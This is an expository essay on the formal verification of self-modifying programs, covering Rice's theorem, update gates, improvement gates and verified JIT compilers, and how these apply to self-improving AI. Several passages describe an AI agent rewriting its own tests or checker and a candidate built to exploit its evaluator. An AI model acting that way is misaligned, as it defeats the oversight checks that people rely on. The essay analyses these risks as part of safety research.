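# Verifying systems that change themselves: how far the methods for self-modifying software carry over to self-improving AI

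## What a software guarantee is, and why self-modification is thought to threaten it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program does what its designers require. Engineers have applied it to compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and to operating-system kernels, the core programs that share out a computer's memory and processor time. They have even applied it to some software that writes new machine code while it runs. Writers disagree about whether it could work for advanced AI. Some think it could not, because of a 1953 theorem that applies to every program. Others point to self-improvement, in which a system changes itself or produces its own successor in order to perform better. Anything proved about the system before such a change may not hold after it.

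### A buffer and a proof

Take a function that stores a value in a buffer, here a block of memory with 16 entries numbered 0 to 15. Writing past the end of a buffer is an old and common security fault, because the write can land on data or code that belongs to something else. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, and for this function it could read: whatever position i and value v the function receives, it never writes outside entries 0 to 15. The code might be:

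```
store(i, v):
    if 0 <= i and i <= 15:
        buffer[i] = v
```

The proof has two cases. If i passes the range check, the function writes to entry i, which lies between 0 and 15. If i fails the check, the function writes nothing. Every i either passes or fails, so the function meets its specification. A 32-bit i has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the proof covers all of them without running the function, while testing covers only the values tried.

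Proofs about real programs can run to many thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in them. Verification engineers therefore write the proof in a formal logic and run it through a proof checker, a program that mechanically confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a permitted rule. Finding the proof can take years of skilled work.

The result is a guarantee, which is a proved statement that a program meets its specification under listed assumptions. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For `store`, this includes the checker, the logic, the compiler that translates the comparison into machine instructions, and the hardware model, which is the proof's description of the processor. It also includes the specification, because it may leave out something the program must do. For example, a useless version of `store` that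 never writes anything would still satisfy the specification above.

Another, easily overlooked assumption is that the code in the proof is the code that runs. If another part of the program overwrites the machine instructions for the comparison, the proof is still valid for the three lines above, but the computer is no longer executing them. Self-modifying code, which writes or alters machine instructions and then executes them, can violate this assumption.

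### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem of 1953 addresses whether a single algorithm could verify every program. It concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. The length of a program's text, which an algorithm can easily check, is not a behavioural property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has that property.

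The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a short article from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives the construction for a safety property, and the same construction works for the buffer. For any program p, one can build a second program q that first runs p in isolation, so that p cannot touch the buffer, and then writes to entry 16. The program q breaks the specification if and only if p stops. An algorithm that judged every such q correctly would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

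Strictly, an out-of-bounds write is an event during execution, not an output, but the construction still works. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) treats entry into a "harmful" state similarly, with an AI system as the verifier. The paper argues that a system that is accurate and trusted at this task cannot also be a human-level reasoner.

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always answers and is always right, but not one that sometimes gives no answer. A commenter on the forum post *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* describes an analyser that passes some programs, rejects others with a reason, and returns the rest to their authors as uncertain. The theorem allows such an analyser to be right about every program it passes or rejects.

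### From all programs to AI

Rice's theorem applies to AI systems because they are programs. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) lists verifying "aligned" behaviour among the engineering tasks whose guarantees, by the theorem, "can never be total". In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show how a verifier would fail. They assume a judge function that marks each output of a model as acceptable or not, and a verifier that decides whether any given model always satisfies the judge. They then build a model that contains the verifier's code, runs that code on itself, and does the opposite of the verdict, so the verifier is wrong about that model whichever way it answers.

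Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to them, and the problem is decidable because a checker could try every case. Melo and colleagues calculate that a neural network with a fixed input of L bits has 2^L inputs to check. For L = 1,000, a very short text, that is roughly 10^301 inputs, far too many to check by brute force.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the broadest claim. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he describes unverifiability as a fundamental limit on checking proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. Rice's theorem appears there only in a list of obstacles, next to hardware failures and proofs of exponential length. His main argument is that trust in a proof depends on trust in whatever checked it, which needs checking in turn, without end. Because of this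 regress, confidence can grow but never reach 100 per cent. He adds that AI differs from other programs by learning new behaviours and acting semi-autonomously in novel situations. He considers it unverifiable because it can itself serve as a verifier, so the same regress applies to it.

The regress is real, but it is not specific to AI. It applies equally to the buffer proof and to every theorem in mathematics, as Yampolskiy accepts. A guarantee in the sense used above holds only if the trusted base is correct, so it does not claim certainty. His argument rules out certainty, but it does not rule out an AI system having a guarantee as good as a kernel's.

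### The parity argument

Set against Rice's theorem in particular, there is a reply that deserves a name, and "the parity argument" fits because it puts AI on a par with other software. In steps:

1. No algorithm decides, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property.
2. Compilers and kernels are programs, so this limit applies to them exactly as it applies to AI systems.
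3. Engineers have nevertheless proved behavioural properties of particular compilers and kernels. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, and the seL4 kernel are the best-known cases.
4. There is no contradiction here, because a proof about one program is not a decision procedure for all programs.
5. An AI system is also a particular program. Rice's theorem therefore cannot, on its own, show that AI is unverifiable in practice.

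CSER makes this case in an article responding to a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, who had concluded from the theorem that nobody can ensure the safety of a superintelligence. CSER objects that "in application we are not interested in arbitrary programs". Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement. One of the article's writers later argued more bluntly, in the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source*, that the reasoning "proves too much", since it would mean that nobody can show anything about any program. The same thread gives Coq as a counterexample in daily use. Coq is a proof assistant with its own programming language, and any program that passes its type check provably halts.

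Alfonseca and colleagues had already answered that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, in which case its safety would depend on theirs. CSER replies that designers could build the system not to run arbitrary programs. That was easier to argue in 2021, before AI agents that write and run programs became ordinary products. Forbidding this now would remove much of what people use them for. A better reply may be that a system can run unknown code within proven limits, as q does with p in the construction above.

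I would not lean on step 5 for more than it claims, or rather, nobody should: it removes an obstacle and supplies no proof.

 

Unlike a trained network, the programs in step 3 were also written with a proof in mind. This difference is the main point of the LessWrong post *design implement and verify*, which argues that Rice's theorem doesn't stop programmers because they develop the code together with the reasons why it works. The post concludes that verifying one big opaque neural network after the fact is hopeless. A commenter replies that big networks are not arbitrary programs either and have structure that a verifier could use. Rice's theorem does not settle this disagreement. Melo and colleagues agree with the post, at least on method, since they want alignment to come from an architecture built from parts and operations that each have a proof.

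### The self-modification reply

Yampolskiy accepts the parity argument for programs that don't change. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) concedes that programs designed with a specific goal in mind "avoid problems with Rice's theorem", and *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls it trivial that people can verify a static tic-tac-toe program from its source code. He objects to extending the argument to programs that change. "Proofs of safety or correctness for the algorithm only apply to particular source code", he writes in the 2015 paper, and somebody has to prove them again after each modification. On this view, the comparison with compilers fails because a verified compiler doesn't change after the proof, whereas a self-improving AI does.

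Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states the reply most sharply in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that a verifier can certify one fixed, finite system at one instant, but argues from a theorem about self-modifying systems that no algorithm can extend the certificate to "whatever the system becomes next". He also rejects letting the standard of safety change along with the system, because a criterion that shifted to match whatever the system did would approve everything. The specification therefore has to stay fixed, and somebody has to renew the proof as the system changes.

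The reply, as Yampolskiy states it, shows only that an old guarantee does not automatically carry over to the modified system. It leaves open whether a new guarantee can be obtained and how much work that would take. He suspects that re-proving slightly modified code may be easier than starting from scratch. His 2022 paper also deliberately considers the worst case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence, on the ground that a solution there would cover simpler cases. But even if the worst case has no solution, the simpler ones may still have one.

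A specification can allow for unexpected behaviour if it doesn't cover everything the system does. For example, `store` accepts any value v, including values that nobody foresaw, and still never writes outside its buffer. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, seems to side with the sceptics when Yampolskiy quotes him on systems with truly unexpected behaviour: "you cannot verify that it is safe, because you just don't know what". His remark is right about a specification that covers everything the system does.

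### Four kinds of change

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper sorts self-modification into three kinds by how much the system gains: changes that only disguise the code, changes that tune its performance, and recursive improvement, in which the system also gets better at improving itself. Other questions matter more for a proof than how much the system gains.

| Change | Who proposes it | What it may alter | Does the specification stay the same? |
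|---|---|---|---|
| Code generated at run time | A generator, the program that produces the new code; a just-in-time (JIT) compiler does this while the program is running | The instructions that the processor executes next, while the generator stays as it was | Yes: the new code must behave as its source program does |
| A new software version | Developers, often with AI tools | Any part of the program | In part: new features need new clauses |
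| An agent editing its own code | The AI agent, which is also the system under verification | Any file it has permission to write, possibly including tests and checks | Only if the agent cannot rewrite it |
| Retraining of weights | A training algorithm, on data that people or other models select | The numbers inside the network, often billions of them | In wording, perhaps, but for most behaviour nobody has written a precise one |

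A valid proof that a new version of `store` stays within its buffer holds whether an engineer or an AI agent wrote the code. The source of the code matters when the verification method depends on knowing in advance what will generate it. With a JIT compiler, for example, engineers can study one fixed generator and prove properties of all the code it will ever produce. Nobody has a comparable description of the edits an AI agent might propose.

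The more serious difference is in what the change may alter. An agent that can write to its own checker can weaken the trusted base, and then passing the check is no longer strong evidence that a proof is valid. A guarantee about a model's single answers also does not cover what a long series of them does. Melo and colleagues observe that a language model with a cap on its output always stops, so a judge function can inspect each answer, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may never stop.

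Retraining is in one respect the mildest change, even though it looks the most drastic. The program text that multiplies the weights can stay the same, and a proof that treats the weights as unknown inputs then holds after every retraining. Melo and colleagues give a small example: if a classifier's last step clips its output to the range from 0 to 1, the output stays in that range whatever the weights are. A claim that the classifier recognises cats does depend on the particular weights, and it can't be proved even before retraining, because nobody has a specification of "cat" to prove it against.

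## What computability theory rules out when a program can change itself

A program that changes itself has the same computing power as one that stays the same, although proponents of the self-modification reply treat the two as different kinds of object. The two do differ when someone wants to know in advance whether the next version will still be safe, but the difference is smaller than the sceptics claim.

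### A fixed program can imitate a changing one

An interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions from memory and carries them out one at a time. Suppose a self-modifying program has its instructions in cells 1 to 100 of an array and its data in the cells after that. If an instruction is "put 7 in cell 40", the interpreter puts 7 in cell 40, and when it later reaches that cell, it carries out whatever instruction the number 7 stands for. The program in the array has rewritten itself, but the interpreter's own text has not changed, and the interpreter produces the same outputs as the self-modifying program.

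*A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* (Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud-Plantey, 2009) defines what a self-modifying program does at each step and shows how to convert any such program into an equivalent one that never modifies itself. The paper was motivated by malware, which often rewrites its code to hide from antivirus tools. An earlier report, *On Self-Modifying Programs* (1972), gives a similar conversion for Ianov schemata, which are flowcharts whose tests and operations have no fixed meaning. The conversion works for the report's basic model, but some programs that grow as they run have no equivalent fixed flowchart. An interpreter avoids this limit because it keeps the growing code in memory, so its own code doesn't need to grow.

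Any question about the outputs of a self-modifying program is therefore also a question about the outputs of a fixed one, and Rice's theorem limits both equally. This doesn't make the proofs easy. Proving a property of the original requires tracking which instructions are in memory at each moment, and proving it of the interpreter requires tracking the same information in the contents of the array.

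A fixed program that imitates a self-modifying one is guaranteed to reproduce only its outputs. Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, accept this classical result and list what it leaves out: clock readings, the order in which parallel tasks run, and hidden processor state such as caches. To detect tampering, their program computes a checksum of its own code, rewrites the checksum routine as it runs, and times itself. A fixed program can reproduce the checksum, but reproducing the timing as well is much harder. In their basic design, the self-modifying routine took about 7.9 times as long as a fixed C++ program that computed the same value, largely because a processor prepares instructions ahead of time and has to start again when they change. Verifying that a program answers within 10 milliseconds, for example, therefore requires a separate argument about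 the real processor.

### Predicting whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-improvement as a sequence of versions. Every program text corresponds to a number x, and φ_x is the function that program x computes, which is undefined for any input on which the program runs forever. A transition operator Φ is an algorithm that takes the number of the current version and always returns the number of the next. From a starting version x0 it produces x1 = Φ(x0), then x2 = Φ(x1), and so on. A version is safe if the function it computes belongs to a chosen set P.

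His main theorem about change, Theorem 7, has three conditions:

- What Φ produces depends only on behaviour, so two programs that compute the same function have successors that compute the same function.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- The silent program, which never outputs anything, counts as unsafe, and Φ leaves it unsafe.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same status, meaning both safe or both unsafe. The proof is short:

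1. Since Φ depends only on behaviour, "Φ preserves the status of this program" is itself a behavioural property of the program.
2. The silent program has this property, because it is unsafe before and after.
3. The safe program that Φ makes unsafe lacks it.
4. The property is therefore non-trivial, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm decides it.

The theorem makes no distinction between AI and ordinary software. If x is a phone's current operating system and Φ(x) is the one an updater installs overnight, the theorem applies to the phone exactly as it would to an AI. Often it will apply to neither, because it requires programs that behave alike to have successors that behave alike. Two programs that behave alike can have different text on line 40, so a patch that replaces that line may give them successors that behave differently. The same problem can arise when an AI agent edits its own code,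 because those edits are also patches.

Gumbau Mezquita draws two corollaries from the theorem. First, no algorithm can decide whether a program's next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. Second, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. He calls such a system narrow, and concludes that a general AI can never have a lasting certificate.

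### Testing the corollary

The corollary doesn't follow, because the theorem is about all programs, including those that were unsafe to begin with, whereas the corollary is only about programs already known to be safe. That restriction can make the question much easier.

His own example shows this. A program counts as safe if it is total, meaning that it gives an output for every input. Φ keeps the program's output on input 0 and makes the new version run forever on every other input, so the new version is never total. If the present version is safe, an algorithm that always prints "no" therefore correctly decides whether the next version will be safe. The theorem still holds for this Φ, but only because no algorithm can always tell whether the starting program was total.

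A small change to the example disproves the other part of the corollary. The new version now begins by running the old one on 0. If the result is 0, the new version behaves as in the original example. If the result is 1 or more, the new version adds 1 to every output of the old one. All three conditions of the theorem hold, because Φ ruins the program that always outputs 0, leaves the silent program silent, and depends only on behaviour. If the starting program outputs 1 on every input, its successors output 2, then 3, and so on, so the behaviour never stops changing. A short induction proves that they are all total.

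The corollary depends on an inference that CSER had already rejected, from "no algorithm gives the right answer for every program" to "no particular system can have a certificate".

However, a result close to the first part of the corollary is true. A program is safe here if it never outputs a forbidden symbol, say "!". Suppose a program is changed so that, on any input, the new version runs the old one on input 0 and outputs "!" if that run stops. This change makes a safe program unsafe exactly when the old version stops on input 0.

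To see that no algorithm can predict this, take any program m and build a program that ignores its input, runs m in isolation, and outputs "a" if m stops. This program is certainly safe, since nothing in it can output "!". Its successor is safe if and only if m never stops. An algorithm that predicted the safety of successors, even only for programs with a proof of safety, would therefore solve the halting problem. (Theorem 7 doesn't cover this case, because the silent program never outputs "!" and so counts as safe.)

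After one step, the system either outputs "!" on every input or outputs nothing, and every later version does the same, so the difficulty has little to do with how much the system keeps changing. It also has nothing to do with AI, since a phone updater that installed whatever this Φ produced would be just as unpredictable.

### Refusing a change instead of predicting it

Updaters don't work this way, and a self-improving system need not either. An update gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect. A sound gate never accepts a change that breaks the specification, and a complete gate never rejects a change that meets it. Suppose a system has a sound gate that examines the text of each proposed version. If the gate accepts, the new version replaces the old. If it rejects, or gives no answer before a deadline, the old version stays. Then:

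1. The first version meets the specification, because somebody proved that it does.
2. Suppose the version now running meets it. After a rejection the same version keeps running. After an acceptance the new version meets the specification, because the gate is sound.
3. By induction, every version that ever runs meets the specification.

The specification is then an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The argument works for any number of changes, whoever proposes them, and doesn't require anyone to predict the proposals. It does require every change to pass through the gate and the gate to stay the same. If the system may also replace the gate, Löb's theorem becomes relevant.

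A gate for the forbidden symbol is easy to build. A fixed piece of code, F, runs any program c inside an interpreter. All of c's output must go through F, which replaces each "!" with a blank. The gate accepts a text if and only if it consists of F followed by some program for F to run. This check only compares characters, so it always finishes. Every program that passes is safe, even if nobody could analyse c. The guarantee holds even if the behaviour changes with every update, as it would if version t output the number t.

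This gate is incomplete because it rejects safe programs that lack F. But if c never outputs "!", then F running c gives the same outputs as c alone. Every safe behaviour is therefore available in a form that the gate accepts. For this specification, the filter slows programs somewhat but achieves safety without any loss of generality.

Certifying some properties reduces the range of functions that a system can compute. One such property is totality, which means that a program finishes on every input. No filter can make a program finish, so totality calls for a gate that accepts only total programs. Let p0, p1, p2 and so on be the programs that the gate accepts, and let d(n) be the output of p_n on input n, plus 1. The function d is computable and total, but no accepted program computes it, because d differs from each p_n on input n. A sound gate for totality therefore always excludes some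 total computable function, and Gumbau Mezquita would be right to say that certification reduces generality in this case.

He does consider renewing the certificate at each step, but objects that a chain of certificates, one per stage, "never composes into a single certificate of persistence". This is correct if somebody checks each version separately, because the safety of versions 1 to 10 doesn't imply that version 11 is safe. With a gate, a single proof shows that every version the gate accepts meets the specification, including versions nobody has written yet.

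The gate can read the new version's text before that version runs, which answers his further objection that the check cannot come before the change, when it would be useful. Checking takes time, and he is right that a system which starts the new version early will run uncertified code until the check finishes. His remedy is to halt the system during the check, which makes it unavailable. An updater can avoid both problems by leaving the old version running while it checks the new one.

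Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem need not apply if Φ is restricted to a small, fixed set of permitted transformations, though he says this would sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement. Some restrictions are that narrow. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code*, for example, covers pushdown systems that can change their own transition rules. These systems model a program's procedure calls with a stack and are weaker than general programs, which makes them easier to analyse. The filter gate is much more permissive, since it admits one version for every possible program c. The theorem therefore need not apply even under restrictions much looser than the ones he describes.

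### What a sound gate turns away

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out how much a gate must miss when it judges programs as they stand, without a filter. In his setting, an AI assistant submits programs, and the gate may approve one only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is "never perform operation X", there is always such evidence of a violation, namely the number of steps after which X occurs, but there is often none of compliance. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs X if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. It passed every test of up to a million steps.

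For every sound gate he also constructs a safe program that the gate does not approve. The program searches for evidence on which the gate would approve it, and performs X if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the gate would approve a program that performs X, which a sound gate cannot do. So there is no such evidence, and the program searches forever and is safe. It needs little code beyond the gate's own checker. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code was 938 to 949 characters.

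Missing this program is a small loss because it never does anything visible. A one-line program that loops forever is just as good, and a gate can easily accept that one.

A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gate can run the program for T steps and check whether it performs X. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives well before step T is wrong. A checker that is much faster on every program must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or none.

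Limiting a program's memory helps no more than limiting its running time, since an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps for some programs that use m bits of memory. Gumbau Mezquita adds that no algorithm can decide for every claim whether it holds on all finite machines, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. He uses this to argue against Melo and colleagues, who had proposed restricting AI to programs that always halt. Like Rice's theorem, this limit applies equally to programs that change themselves and programs that don't. Particular claims about infinitely many finite cases can still be proved, and programmers use induction to prove, for example, that a routine sorts lists of every length.

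Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test of eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, while a test of 128 steps missed none at any length. The hard cases were programs he had written to defeat the gate. Random programs are a poor model of what an AI agent would submit, though, and he makes no claim about deployed agents.

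Software engineers already use incomplete gates. Pérez-Acle cites the eBPF verifier, which decides whether small extension programs may run inside an operating-system kernel. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, some of which are safe. More generally, he considers a gate workable if it accepts every program it is required to accept and no forbidden one. The gate may accept or reject any other program, and an engineer can set the requirements to suit the checker.

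### Gates that test, and gates that watch other gates

Gumbau Mezquita has two further theorems about checking a changing system. One concerns a verifier that tests each version on a finite set of inputs, which may grow from stage to stage, and passes every version that behaves correctly on all of them. For any such verifier, there is a sequence of versions that all pass and all violate the specification. Version t behaves correctly on the inputs that the verifier will test at stage t, and incorrectly elsewhere.

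This is a sound argument against relying on tests, and it applies equally to an updater that does so. He extends it to every verifier, arguing that a verifier that finishes can inspect only a bounded part of a program's behaviour. That is true of a verifier that only runs programs, but a verifier can also analyse their code, as the filter gate and the proof for `store` both do.

His other theorem applies Yampolskiy's regress of checkers to AI systems that supervise one another. He argues that each supervisor must be as general as the system below it, that it will also modify itself, and that its continued correctness is then undecidable for the reasons given in Theorem 7. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the supervisor modifies itself, so the theorem doesn't cover a small proof checker that never changes. Phone vendors sometimes replace the updater along with the rest of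 the phone's software, but they can choose when to do it, and the designer of an AI system can likewise choose when to replace its checker.

### When the gate has to recognise an improvement

A safe version may still be worse than the one it replaces, so a gate for self-improvement may also have to check quality. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study gates of this kind in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Let p be the current program, q a proposed replacement and J the true score. The gate is an algorithm that always stops and either accepts or rejects q. Here, a gate is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

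They prove that no gate is both, even for a very simple score: J is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from the 1930s, makes it possible to write programs that use their own code. So there is a program q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and then does the following:

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no improvement, and the gate is unsound.
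- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is an improvement, and the gate is incomplete.

The candidate is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem once p is fixed. They add an explicit candidate that uses the gate to defeat it, which they see as the formal counterpart of an AI system that learns to exploit its evaluator.

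The paper then considers several ways around the theorem. One is to require only a search procedure that finds an improvement whenever the proposals include one, and to let it read the code of the program generating them. This fails too, because the generator can offer a candidate that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if not, alongside only copies of p. Randomness doesn't help, because an algorithm can simulate every sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict. Hiding the gate's code stops a proposer from building the bad candidate deliberately, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human.

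The same theorem applies to ordinary software updaters. No phone updater can accept all better versions and only better versions. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. Checking a proof with each update gives a more useful sound gate, though it will still reject infinitely many improvements. An ordinary updater differs from a self-improving AI system in who writes the proposed changes. A vendor's programmers have little reason to write an operating system that behaves well only if the updater rejects it. But an AI system trained to get its changes accepted, whether or not they are improvements, is under pressure to find the gate's mistakes.

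Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting the search. They allow T steps to evaluate each program, consider at most B proposals, and limit the time for generating each one. They also replace the true score with a measured score that counts only what a program does within T steps. The gate can then test every proposal within these limits. It always finishes, never picks a proposal that fails to raise the measured score, and finds one that raises it if any of them does. The self-defeating candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. They also formalised these three theorems in Lean, a proof assistant.

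The guarantee concerns the measured score only, and a sequence of updates can exploit that without any trickery. Suppose there are six tasks. The starting version solves all six, but takes slightly too long over each of them for the result to count. Each update makes one more task fast and gives up on another:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late to count | Failed | Measured score | True score |
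|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The measured score rises with each update, so the gate accepts them all, even though the true score falls from 6 to 3. With 2k tasks, the measured score can rise from 0 to k as the true score falls from 2k to k. None of these programs refers to the gate or to itself. The same thing could happen to a database whose developers tune each release against a timed benchmark.

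The guarantee about the measured score composes across rounds, so after three rounds the score is 3, as promised. The guarantee never covered the true score, which drops in the first round. Moser and colleagues present this as a failure of the guarantees to compose, which isn't quite right. The induction argument preserves whatever is in the specification given to the gate, and the fault lies in that specification.

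They recommend repeating the evaluation periodically with a larger budget. In the example, this would reveal the slow successes and therefore the loss, but a longer delay would hide them again. They leave open how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule.

A stricter gate could require a proof that the new version solves every task the old one solves, however long either version takes. The set of solved tasks could then never shrink, over any number of rounds. By Rice's theorem, the gate would reject some harmless changes. It would also reject version 1 in the table, which fails a task that version 0 solved.

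## Verifying the generator once: JIT compilers and self-modifying code

An update gate checks each change after it is proposed. A just-in-time compiler produces machine code while the user waits, and checking a separate proof for every piece would take much of the time the compiler is meant to save. Engineers have instead proved once, in advance, that all the code a particular compiler can produce is correct. An AI system that writes code is also a generator, so the same approach might seem to apply.

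### One proof for code that does not exist yet

The generator G turns a source program s into machine code G(s). Verifying G means proving that G(s) behaves as s does for every source program s, a property called semantic preservation. The proof doesn't depend on the choice of s, so it covers programs that nobody has written yet, just as the proof for `store` covered positions that nobody had tried.

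Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying G, because G is one particular program that assembles its output from a small number of templates an engineer can study. Semantic preservation does not guarantee that s itself is correct. If somebody deletes the range check from `store`, a verified compiler will produce machine code without it.

Most proofs of this kind use a simulation. The engineer first defines when a state of the source program corresponds to a state of the machine, for example when both hold the same numbers and have reached the same point in the program. The engineer then proves that this correspondence is an invariant by showing, for each kind of source instruction, that if the states correspond before it, they correspond after it. A language has a finite number of instruction kinds, so the engineer can check them all, and induction extends the result to runs of any length.

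### A translation by hand

Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010) presented what he believed to be the first verification of a JIT compiler against a realistic model of self-modifying code. The compiler produces code for x86, the instruction set that most PCs use. Its source language works on a stack of 32-bit numbers and has eight instructions: push, pop, subtract, swap, three kinds of jump, and stop. The compiler translates each instruction into a fixed sequence of bytes, in which only constants and jump distances vary.

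Three of the processor's registers have fixed roles. The register eax holds the top number of the stack, edi holds the memory address of the number below it, and edx holds the address to jump to at the end. The notation [edi] means the number stored at the address in edi.

For example, a user could type `s-.`, which means "swap, subtract, stop", and run it on a stack with 3 on top and 10 below.

| Source instruction | Bytes the JIT writes | What the processor does | eax | [edi] |
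|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 3 | 10 |
| swap | 87 07 | Exchanges eax and [edi] | 10 | 3 |
| subtract | 2B 07 | Subtracts [edi] from eax | 7 | 3 |
| stop | FF E2 | Jumps to the address in edx | 7 | 3 |

In the source language, swap turns the stack 3, 10 into 10, 3. Subtract then replaces the top number with the top minus the second, which gives 7, 3. The machine code gives the same result at each step.

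The general proof of the swap case uses x and y in place of 3 and 10. Swap should leave y on top of x, and the exchange instruction leaves y in eax and x in [edi]. For subtract, both sides use 32-bit arithmetic, so they agree even when the result is too large or too small to fit. The argument doesn't depend on the values or on where the stack is in memory.

Jumps take more work because x86 instructions differ in length. Myreen's example program for the greatest common divisor has seven instructions, and the last one starts at byte 30 of the machine code. A jump to byte 29 or 31 would land in the middle of an instruction, and the processor would misread the bytes there. Myreen reports that the proof exposed such off-by-one errors early.

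### Code as data, and a cache that may be out of date

The processor does not always execute the bytes that the JIT wrote, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. A processor keeps copies of instructions in an instruction cache, which may still hold the old instructions after a program writes new ones to memory. If the JIT has just changed the bytes at some address from 2B 07 to 87 07, the processor may still subtract when it should exchange.

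Myreen therefore models the memory and the instruction cache separately. Programs read and write data only in memory, while the processor fetches each instruction from the cache if a copy is there. Before every instruction, the modelled cache can drop any set of entries and reload any set from memory. This is more freedom than a real cache has, so a proof that holds for every possible update also holds for the updates a real cache makes. According to Intel's manual in 2009, new code is safe to run after a jump, but it was unclear which jumps qualify. Myreen assumed as little as he could, namely that a jump to an address held in a register clears the cache.

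He then needed a way to reason about programs on this model. A Hoare logic, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare, works with statements of the form {P} C {Q}. In Myreen's version, this means that if P holds and the code C is present, the machine will reach a state in which Q holds. Earlier logics treated C as fixed text that the program can't touch. Myreen showed that {P} C {Q} is equivalent to a statement with no separate code at all:

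{P and C is in memory, ready to execute} ∅ {Q and C is in memory, ready to execute}

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set of code. "Ready to execute" means that the program has permission to execute those bytes and that the cache has no outdated copy of them. Code is therefore data that is ready to execute. When the JIT writes 87 07 to memory, those bytes are data until a register jump turns them into code. His logic also guarantees that an instruction leaves everything not mentioned in P unchanged, so a proof about two bytes remains valid inside a larger program.

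The final theorem is about a fixed block of about 410 bytes, the JIT compiler itself. It assumes that memory holds the text of a source program, that there is enough room for the output, and that the source program would eventually reach its stop instruction. Under these assumptions, execution of the block always finishes and leaves the stack as the source program would have left it. The theorem doesn't cover source programs that run forever, or the small C wrapper that requests executable memory from the operating system.

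This first version writes all its machine code before running any of it. Myreen also verified a second version that translates only the parts a program reaches, so the code changes as it runs. Each branch to untranslated code starts as five bytes that call the generator. The generator translates the missing part and overwrites those bytes with a direct jump of the same length. The invariant allows either form at each branch, but allows a direct jump only if its target has been translated. Both forms lead to the right place, so the proof doesn't need to predict which branches the program will take. The invariant also requires the generator itself to stay intact. The second version took 2,550 lines of proof, about twice as many as the first.

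### Programs that patch themselves

Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg had already dropped the assumption that code stays fixed in 2007. Their logic describes a program as a collection of code blocks, several of which may occupy the same address at different times. For example, address 100 might sometimes hold a block that adds 1 to a counter and sometimes one that adds 2. Each block has its own precondition and its own proof. Verifying a jump to address 100 requires proving which block is there at that moment.

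They checked the logic in the Coq proof assistant and applied it to many small programs, some of which generate code as they run. Myreen points out that none of these programs is a full JIT compiler and that the logic does not model the instruction cache. The logic also proves only that a program gives the right result if it finishes, whereas Myreen's own logic proves that the program finishes. Part of this work has since been automated. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes an analyser, proved correct in Coq, that extracts memory-safety properties from machine code. Its developers ran it on several of the 2007 programs.

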